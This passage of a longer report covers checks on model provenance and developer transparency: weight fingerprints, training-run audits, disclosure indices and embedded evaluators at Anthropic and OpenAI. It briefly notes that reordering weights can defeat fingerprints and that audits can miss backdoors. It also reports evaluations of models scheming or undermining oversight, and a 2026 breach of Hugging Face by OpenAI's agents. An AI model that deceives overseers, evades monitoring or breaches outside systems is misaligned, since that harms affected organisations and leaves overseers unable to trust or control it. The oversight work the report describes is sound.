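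Upstage could in theory have copied layers into different positions, so Sionic also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers in the same position and 0.011 for the others. Sionic also checked whether INTELLECT-3 matched its parent only because its developer had not fine-tuned the LayerNorm weights. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of those weights in the first three layers, but fewer than 10% in most later layers.

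Sionic compared fewer than 0.0002% of Solar's weights and considered LayerNorm weights insufficient to decide whether the model was independent. Someone could also defeat an entry-by-entry correlation by reordering the 4,096 positions consistently throughout the network, which would bring the correlation down to roughly zero without changing the model's outputs. The result therefore makes it very unlikely that Solar is an ordinary fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, but it doesn't rule out a disguised copy.

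Upstage also overstated its case in its defence. Kim said the disputed weights were about 0.0004% of Solar and that this showed the other 99.9996% to be completely different. KoreaTechDesk then reported that only 0.0004% of the weights matched. But that figure is the share of Solar's weights that are LayerNorm weights. Each of the model's 48 layers has two sets of 4,096 LayerNorm multipliers, which makes about 393,000 weights, or 0.0004% of 100 billion. Comparing them cannot show whether the rest of the model matches.

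### Fingerprints that survive changes to the weights

Researchers have developed more robust tests, called fingerprints, to decide whether one model descends from another. Sionic recommended two of them, HuRef and REEF, for further work on Solar and on open models generally.

In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues (2023) treat a model's weights as one long vector and observe that its direction settles during the main training run and barely moves during later training. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors' directions match, is more reliable here because most weights in a model's large matrices are scattered around zero, so no shared positive mean inflates the score. Reordering the weights would change the vector's direction, so the method compares combinations of weight matrices that stay the same after reordering.

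*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, explains how HuRef turns these combinations into an image that people can compare by eye. A developer can support the image with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal the data behind it. In principle, a developer could answer an accusation of copying without publishing its weights.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare activations instead of weights:

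1. Run the same 200 texts through both models and record the activations at one layer.
2. For each model, calculate how similar its activations are for every pair of texts, which gives a table of 200 rows and 200 columns.
3. Remove the averages from both tables and calculate the cosine similarity between them. This measure is called centred kernel alignment.

Step 3 removes the averages, which avoids the error in the original Solar comparison. The tables don't depend on the order of the activations, so reordering them doesn't change the score, and the two models can be different sizes.

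When Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the parent, models derived from it scored 0.96 on average and unrelated models 0.24. They report that REEF still worked on models that had been trained further on up to 700 billion tokens, had lost up to 90% of their weights, or had been merged with another model. Comparisons of the weights themselves, including HuRef's, can fail under these conditions.

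Finding a model's exact parent is harder than finding its family. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 22 models, with close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 of them and in the top three for 21. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that HuRef and REEF are both nearly perfect at naming just the family.

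That paper proposes a different fingerprint, based on how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Safety training largely produces this difference, so a change in the fingerprint can also reveal tampering with a model's safeguards.

A determined copier might still evade these tests. REEF's mathematical guarantee covers reordering and uniform rescaling, but not training a copy specifically to shift its activations. Activations also depend on the training data, so a middling score might reflect shared data rather than shared weights. Both methods compare a model with a suspected parent, which outsiders can't do if the parent is closed. Comparing weights would also miss a new model trained on another model's replies, because this kind of training copies no weights.

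### What the training records added

Even a perfect comparison with GLM-4.5-Air could not show that Solar was trained from random weights, because Upstage might have started from another model. Upstage's training records provided direct evidence about Solar's starting point.

Training logs record the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens its loss should start at around ln(196,000), or 12.2. A model that starts from finished weights would normally begin much lower. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage's loss curves started high and fell gradually over about three months of training, while scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose steadily. Switching a finished model to a new tokenizer would also raise its starting loss, so the slow growth in ability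 is better evidence of training from scratch than the high starting loss.

Logs shown at a briefing are not enough to prove a whole training run, because they are the developer's own files and the audience can't tell whether they are complete or genuine. Checkpoints are stronger evidence if outsiders can have copies. Outsiders can then run each one and see whether the series leads to the published weights.

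Ko could make the accusation, and others could test it, only because Upstage and Zhipu had both published their weights. Those weights were enough to discredit the 96.8% figure and to show that ordinary fine-tuning from GLM-4.5-Air was very unlikely. But Upstage's broader claim, that it had trained Solar from scratch, depended on the company's records.

### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs the project, had defined an independent model in its original notice. Such a model is one whose Korean developer carries out everything from design to pre-training (the main training run), as opposed to a fine-tuned foreign model. In its account of the January results, Digital Today describes three sides to the assessment:

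- **Technical:** the team designs the architecture, gathers the data and trains the whole model. It may use open source components, but it must initialise the weights (reset them to their untrained starting values) and then train them itself.
- **Policy:** the team can develop and run the model at any time without outside control or restrictive licences.
- **Ethical:** the team follows licence terms and discloses what it drew on.

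Ten outside experts assessed the teams' independence by reading their technical reports and training logs, so the ministry relied mainly on records rather than on fingerprints of the finished weights.

It announced the results on 15 January, and Upstage advanced along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that all the teams except Naver had met the requirements to design and train their own models. Experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited earlier work, but they considered this an ethical failing rather than a technical one, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

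### Why the ministry removed Naver Cloud

The ministry removed Naver Cloud over reused weights. On scores alone, only NC AI would have been eliminated, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The same article reports that the government said Naver had used encoder weights from Alibaba's Qwen model without modification. An encoder converts images, video or sound into numbers that a language model can process.

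Accounts differ on whether Naver trained the encoder further. Ryu said Naver acknowledged in its technical report that its video and audio encoders used an open model's weights unchanged, in a "frozen state". But NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a technical report on the model named in press coverage of the dispute, describes a vision encoder with Qwen2.5-VL's architecture that stayed "unfrozen throughout training". Its architecture section doesn't mention an audio encoder, so Ryu may have meant another Naver report. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* also says Naver fine-tuned some of the Qwen weights.

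The discrepancy probably didn't affect the outcome. At the same briefing, Ryu said a team that used an open model needed to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Fine-tuning an encoder that starts with Qwen's weights would not meet that condition either.

Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the system. The ministry did not consider this explanation because the evaluation had already ended. Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. In June it announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026).

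According to Ryu, the decisive evidence was Naver's own documentation. If teams can be disqualified based on what they disclose, they have a reason to disclose less, unless someone also checks the weights. The encoder would have suited such a check, because weights copied without modification match their source exactly and can be identified without sophisticated fingerprinting.

Some critics questioned the rule itself. Lee Kyung-jeon, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that a team need not start from scratch if it has the right to modify and run its model independently. This is a strong argument if the aim is to avoid dependence on a foreign supplier, because Alibaba can't withdraw weights that Naver has already downloaded under a permissive licence. It is weaker if the aim is for Korean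 companies to learn how to train every part of a model. That was Ryu's reason for the minimum requirement; he said teams should not free-ride on other developers' training experience.

The ministry promised more specific criteria for the second evaluation, including scores based on how much of the training each team did itself. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the independence and usability category rose from 10 to 15 points out of 100, under criteria agreed with the teams. Experts again checked each model against minimum standards for independence.

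In August the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Ryu attributed the decision to lower marks for usability and applicability, not to doubt about the origin of Motif's model. The ministry had not yet set the detailed scoring for the third round.

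## What must be published besides the weights?

Solar's published weights could not show that Upstage had trained the model from scratch. Weights also don't reveal which text a model learned from, what the developer filtered out, how many earlier versions it rejected, or whether it followed the training method in its technical report. James Landay told Stanford HAI that this rules out whole lines of research, such as studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions.

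Rejected versions matter because the developer chooses which version the public sees. If it trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Developers seldom describe their failures, but Donaghy and colleagues describe two from the development of OPEN-1B, a small language model that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. In one early run, a fault in the code stopped part of the network from receiving any training signal, and the run slowly became unstable after about 116 billion tokens. Another run became unstable after about 2,000 steps. Gensyn changed the design both times, and nobody could have learned this from the final weights.

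### Training data and filters

The name of a data source reveals little about what a model learned from it. Developers often cite Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without explaining which pages they kept or how they changed them. One source in OPEN-1B's recipe is FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages scored for educational value. Gensyn kept only the pages that scored at least 3, about a quarter of them. Filters can also introduce bias. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) cites an earlier study of a large web dataset whose filters removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minorities.

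Outsiders also need the training data to interpret test scores. If the test questions were in that data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. A developer can measure this overlap and publish the result, but outsiders can't confirm it without the data.

### Matching OLMo's answers to its training text

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. For one 32-billion-weight version, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much for anyone to read. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of it for passages matching a reply from the model:

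1. Find every stretch of the reply that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match. Stretches may not continue past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the reply. Long stretches with rare words count as distinctive.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how well they match the whole conversation, and show them beside the reply.

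The first step is fast because Ai2 has already sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. A computer can find a phrase in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion entries. If the phrase isn't there, the search ends where it would have been, and one of the two neighbouring entries matches as much of the phrase's beginning as any entry in the data. So one search from each position in the reply finds the longest match starting there. The tool took 4.5 seconds on average for replies of about 460 tokens.

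In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the same words in the training data and linked to the web page they came from, so the user could judge whether to trust the source. In another, OLMo solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of its working, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the data from the later stages of training. This suggests that the model may have been repeating a calculation from its training data, but it doesn't show that the problem itself was in the data, because the line is a textbook formula.

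Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that the document caused the reply, because the model might have written the same words without it. The tool also can't find a source that the model paraphrased, and it has trouble with computer code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, so for passages longer than 15 tokens the tool scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source first.

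Researchers need other methods to identify causes, and these also depend on open data. According to Ai2, the company Goodfire used OLMo's published data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then tested targeted fixes. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence on the model's social reasoning. Ai2 has an interest in promoting such results, but the data is public, so anyone with enough computing power can check them. Smaller models reduce the computing power needed. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, including their intermediate checkpoints and training code.

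### Faults outside the weights

Some faults are in the code that prepares a model's input, so examining the weights alone would miss them. A November 2026 audit of power-grid models found several such faults.

Grid operators must decide how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any lines. Researchers train models to approximate this calculation quickly. A grid file lists junctions and lines in rows, and reordering the rows doesn't change the grid, so it shouldn't change the model's answer either. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, devised 13 ways of rewriting a grid file without changing the underlying problem. They tested 17 models and variants on these rewrites, and every one gave different answers for at least six.

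Two of the 17 were trained models with published weights, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M. In GridSFM-Open, the audit found four likely faults, all in the steps before the neural network:

- The code picks up to 64 reference junctions partly by their position in the file, so renumbering the junctions changes the selection.
- When the code joins the lists of lines and transformers, it counts the lists instead of their entries. This is a plain indexing bug.
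- The code records which way power flows along each line even when the flow is practically zero and its direction is just rounding noise.
- The code describes loops in the grid in a way that depends on the order of the rows.

To locate the faults, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair replaced the intermediate values from the rewritten file with those from the original. In one case, on a 500-junction test grid, this reduced the mismatch from 30.5 to 0.00005. Larger differences remained for other rewrites, and nobody has yet tested a repaired model. Reordering the rows typically changed the generation cost implied by the model's answer by 23%. The answers also broke the grid's physical limits, so this figure measures inconsistency rather than an operator's financial loss.

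The audit also compared each trained model with untrained copies, which had the same code but random weights. If an untrained copy fails a test, the cause must be in the design or the input code, because the copy has learned nothing. Training did not fix these failures, as the trained and untrained versions passed and failed the same tests overall. It usually made the inconsistency larger, typically by a factor of about seven. That factor may be misleading, because an untrained network may look consistent simply by giving nearly the same answer to everything.

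An outsider can build the untrained copies from the code alone, but also needs the weights to test what the model learned. Of the models that could handle changing grid layouts, only two had compatible weights and code that ran, so the audit of trained models covered only those two.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair also found that one software setting can greatly change a model's measured error. When they trained one model on rewritten files, its error appeared to fall by 87%, mostly because of a mismatch in the test. The model used one mathematical routine on graphics chips during training, but the audit used a different one on ordinary processors. When the researchers changed only this routine, the average error of the version trained without rewritten files rose from 0.0125 to 0.0885, although its weights were the same.

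Their list of the minimum an outsider needs to repeat such a test is therefore mostly documentation:

- a specific version of the model that runs, with checksums and a fixed software environment
- the input format, including units, the order of columns and any rescaling
- the meaning and unit of each output
- the grids used in training
- any claim that the model ignores a particular kind of rewriting
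- one worked example, from the original file to the final numbers

An online service can replace the weights in this list if its version is fixed and it accepts the same documented files. Such a service would be enough to detect an inconsistency, but finding the indexing bug also required the source code. For a language model, the equivalent details would include the tokenizer, the conversation format and the software version.

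### Why nobody can exactly repeat ordinary training

Even complete documentation is only the developer's description of what it did. For ordinary models, others can't verify that description by following the published recipe and checking whether it produces the same weights.

Rounding makes a training run hard to reproduce exactly, just as it does generated text. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but different chips can add numbers in different orders and so get slightly different results. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these differences carry forward and the two runs end with different weights.

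An auditor who retrains a model such as OLMo will therefore get slightly different weights even if Ai2 followed its recipe perfectly. The auditor can't tell whether rounding or an undeclared change caused the difference. Statistical checks exist, but Donaghy and colleagues argue that they could miss a backdoor, because a developer can plant one with only a few training examples.

Many software packages have a "deterministic" mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine. Gensyn wanted identical results on different kinds of machine, down to the last bit. Its software library, RepOps, removes several sources of variation:

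| Source of variation | What RepOps does |
|---|---|
| Chips add long lists of numbers in different orders | Uses one fixed order everywhere |
| Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, and others round twice | Always rounds twice |
| Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero | Treats them as zero on every chip |
| Random number generators differ between chips | Calculates each random number from a published seed and its position in the sequence |

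The order of the training data also has to stay the same, but it normally depends on how many machines share the work. Gensyn arranged its text into a single numbered series of windows of about 4,100 tokens each, in an order that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. With R chips, chip r takes every window whose number leaves a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing the number of chips changes which chip reads a window but not which windows belong to a step, so a single computer can process the same windows one after another.

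### How many auditors can check one training run

OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 Nvidia H100 chips for about 28 days. Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a hash (checksum) of the run's full state at every step.

To check a step, an auditor does the following:

1. Load the state of the run just before the step.
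2. Rebuild the step's batch of text from the seed and the published data.
3. Do the work of all 48 chips in turn on one machine, adding up the results in the same order as the original cluster.
4. Update the weights, calculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

Gensyn published checkpoints only every 100 steps, so an auditor checking a step in between would presumably have to replay the steps from the previous checkpoint. Gensyn's software runs on ordinary processors, Nvidia chips and Apple computers.

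One H100 would need more than three years to repeat the whole run, so Gensyn proposes that many auditors check different steps. Each step starts from the previous step's result. If the initial weights are right and every step passes, the final weights must have come from the declared data and code.

Checking only some of the steps gives a much weaker guarantee. If auditors check a randomly chosen fraction f of the steps and the developer has tampered with k of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

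1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Auditors who checked a tenth of the steps would have a 65% chance of catching a developer that tampered with ten steps, but only a 10% chance if it tampered with one. A few examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, so it matters that auditors check nearly every step. Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked. They did get one test of the method when their own run stopped and restarted several times, and they compared hashes for the steps they had to repeat.

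### The cost in speed and quality

Chips are fast partly because they can add numbers in whatever order suits them, so a fixed order slows them down. Gensyn compared its software with a well-optimised version of PyTorch, the standard training software, and measured how many tokens each processed per second:

| Training software | 8 chips | 48 chips |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
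| RepOps, without hashes | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| RepOps, with a hash at every step | 40,000 | 169,400 |

Gensyn puts the training slowdown at about five times, but this leaves out the time spent on hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the released run, training on 48 chips was 6.7 times slower than with PyTorch. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by calculating the hashes on the graphics chips.

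To limit the slowdown, Gensyn did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 16-bit numbers in its PyTorch comparison. By the end of training, OPEN-1B's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of the same design trained in PyTorch, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 18% lower on average. OPEN-1B also averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. Most of that gap may be because Ai2 trained OLMo on ten times as many tokens, but Gensyn says the slow software was one reason it could not train on more.

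Given what the method requires, a leading developer is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily. Kimi K3 has about 1,700 times as many weights as OPEN-1B, and nobody has shown that one person could replay a step of a model that size on home equipment.

### What a passed audit leaves open

A complete, successful audit would rule out undeclared data and secret changes to the weights during the main training run, but it would not show that the declared data is harmless. If someone had put poisoned examples into one of the public web datasets that Gensyn used, every step would still pass. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, but claim that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This is too strong, because the auditor would know exactly which text went in but would still have to discover what the model learned from 400 billion tokens of it.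 They also note that some biases are hard to detect until somebody studies the relevant subject.

The audit also covers only the base model. If a company fine-tuned OPEN-1B into a chatbot, it would need to record that training in the same way. A replay doesn't show why Gensyn chose this design over others it tried.

Gensyn would benefit commercially if customers or regulators began to expect this kind of proof, and the paper calls Gensyn's RepOps software "proprietary". Auditors also depend on RepOps for the replay, so an error in it could appear in both the original run and the check. A second, independently written version would strengthen the evidence. Still, Gensyn has published more than most developers do, and enough for outsiders to test its main claim.

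### How much developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four questions cover how the company built its main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those 13 submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the information on the other six, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

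The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 companies adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Companies that published weights were not always open about other things. IBM and AI21 Labs, which both release weights, scored an average of 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far more influential, averaged 30. That is below the average for all 13 companies, most of which keep their main models closed.

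Only part of the 17-point drop from 2024 reflects a real decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, explains that the researchers changed the questions and made several of them harder. Companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. But AI21 Labs did stop disclosing some information. In 2024 it disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it did not, even though its total score has risen since 2023.

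Islam and Zaman applied 24 of the index's pre-training requirements to individual models instead of companies. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families, using technical reports and other official documents available up to August 2026. On average, the 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 of the requirements, while the 14 open source releases, which include OLMo, Pythia and Switzerland's Apertus, met 16.1. Part of this gap results from the method, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of data and code both to classify the releases and to score them.

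They also compared each release with the one before it. Scores fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

| Family | Scores out of 24, from oldest release to newest |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| OLMo (Ai2) | 15, 17, 17 |

A model's total score can rise or stay the same even when its developer stops publishing some details. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share of training text that came from each, but Meta's later reports contain no equivalent list. The score rose again with Llama 3.1 because Meta described its filtering in more detail, but readers still could not tell where the text came from. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three items and lost three others, including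 the amount of computing used for the final training run.

These scores have several weaknesses. An AI model did the first round of scoring. Both researchers then checked every item, but the second researcher could see the first researcher's decisions. Older models have had longer to accumulate documents. A release also lost points if its developer didn't say that earlier information still applied. Some criteria were so strict that no release received credit for giving outsiders access to its data, not even OLMo, whose data anyone can download. A low score is therefore better evidence of incomplete documentation than of deliberate secrecy. DeepSeek's steady fall is still notable, because its models became much more prominent over the same period.

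Islam and Zaman suggest a remedy that would take little work. With each release, the developer would list which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed and where to find the evidence.

### The reasons for withholding data

Developers have three main reasons for not publishing their training data: copyright, privacy and competition.

The copyright risk is real. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled the lawsuit *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. Critics can reply that the prospect of such lawsuits gives authors a reason to want disclosure, and that secrecy protects the developer rather than the people whose work it used. This reply is strongest where the developer copied works unlawfully, and weaker where it trained on the text lawfully but has no right to share it.

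Privacy is a better reason to withhold the raw text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their search tool makes it easier to find personal details and copyrighted material in OLMo's data. Publishing a dataset would expose far more text than publishing the weights does. People can already extract some training text from published weights, but in the tests on Books3, most models had memorised little of most books.

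Copyright and privacy don't explain everything that developers leave out. Stating what share of the text is in each language wouldn't reveal anyone's personal details or copy anyone's book, yet only two of the 27 open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's study met the requirement to state it. None met the requirement for training code. Competition is a more plausible explanation, since the mix of data and the training methods help make one model better than another.

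Landay answers the competition argument by saying that the main advances behind today's models came from published research that other laboratories could build on. This shows that openness benefits the field, but not that it benefits the company that publishes. IBM's score of 95 is more direct evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, though none of the leading open-weight models comes from IBM. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. Companies that fear losing an advantage will probably not disclose more unless customers or laws require it.

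A developer can disclose information about its training data without publishing all of it. It could report how much the data overlaps with each test, which would reveal little about its methods. It could give the share of text from each type of source, or publish a summary of the kind that EU law now requires. It could also run a search tool like OLMo's on its private data and let outsiders submit queries, although the matching passages might be private or under copyright. Outsiders would learn more from any of these than from the weights alone, but they would still have to trust the developer's answers unless someone independent could check them against the data.

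## Can a model be inspected without being released to everyone?

A developer can let independent reviewers check its model and records without publishing either. It can keep the weights on its own machines and give chosen researchers more access than ordinary customers get, which is often called structured access. It can bring auditors into its offices, or publish its own results with enough evidence for others to check them. But all of these methods leave the developer with a good deal of control over what outsiders see.

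### Research access without a download

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations use their own methods to test early checkpoints of its models before release. For GPT-5, these organisations tested how well the model could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. They also tested whether it would deceive people or undermine human oversight.

Structured access could allow deeper inspection if the developer ran white-box tests for researchers and returned only the results. The developer would see every test, though, and the researchers would have to trust that the results came from the right model.

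Outside testing can also come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before any customer uses it, and the danger depends partly on the company's procedures. The same objection applies to published weights, which outsiders usually receive even later.

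### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026, several leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to their training, testing and use of models, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic was the first to announce details. On 15 October, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

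Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms come from Anthropic's statements as reported by Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

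Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, although Anthropic chose METR itself. The EU's legal power to demand access to some models is a closer parallel to bank examination.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should be independent experts who own no shares in the company they evaluate. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

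### What Anthropic's redactions removed

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

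An invited auditor can publicly disagree with the company it reviews. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR read a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers may still be unable to check the auditor. On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.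 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, a much broader scope than the categories it described in October. It is unclear how the two sets of terms relate.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

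METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was less heavily redacted. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That report was about whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, while the November assessment dealt with how Anthropic improves its models, which its competitors would like to know. Private audits may therefore be hardest to check when they concern a company's research methods.

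### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Some released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and staff |
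| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from that run, transcripts of the model's work, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Model internals, which it will analyse with its own software |

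METR's agreement also includes a preliminary plan for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. Its pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

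OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction because one of the main reasons to work inside a company is to examine models before the public can use them. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will see them.

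Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the deal.

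Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September.

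### What would make an auditor independent?

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. According to the letter, an evaluator:

- should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with the company it evaluates, or accept payment that depends on its findings
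- should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties
- should be able to publish its findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety
- should have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report

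Transluce meets the condition on money by taking no payment, and a fixed fee like the one Accenture might receive could meet it too. OpenAI controls what Transluce can see, which does not meet the condition on access. OpenAI can also seek to redact any "non-public information", which appears to go further than the letter allows. Anthropic's October terms with METR come closer on both points, but its November redactions were broader than those terms suggest.

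The length of an assessment also matters. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every three months. By that standard, OpenAI's six-week and four-month pilots are only a start. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Four levels of assurance

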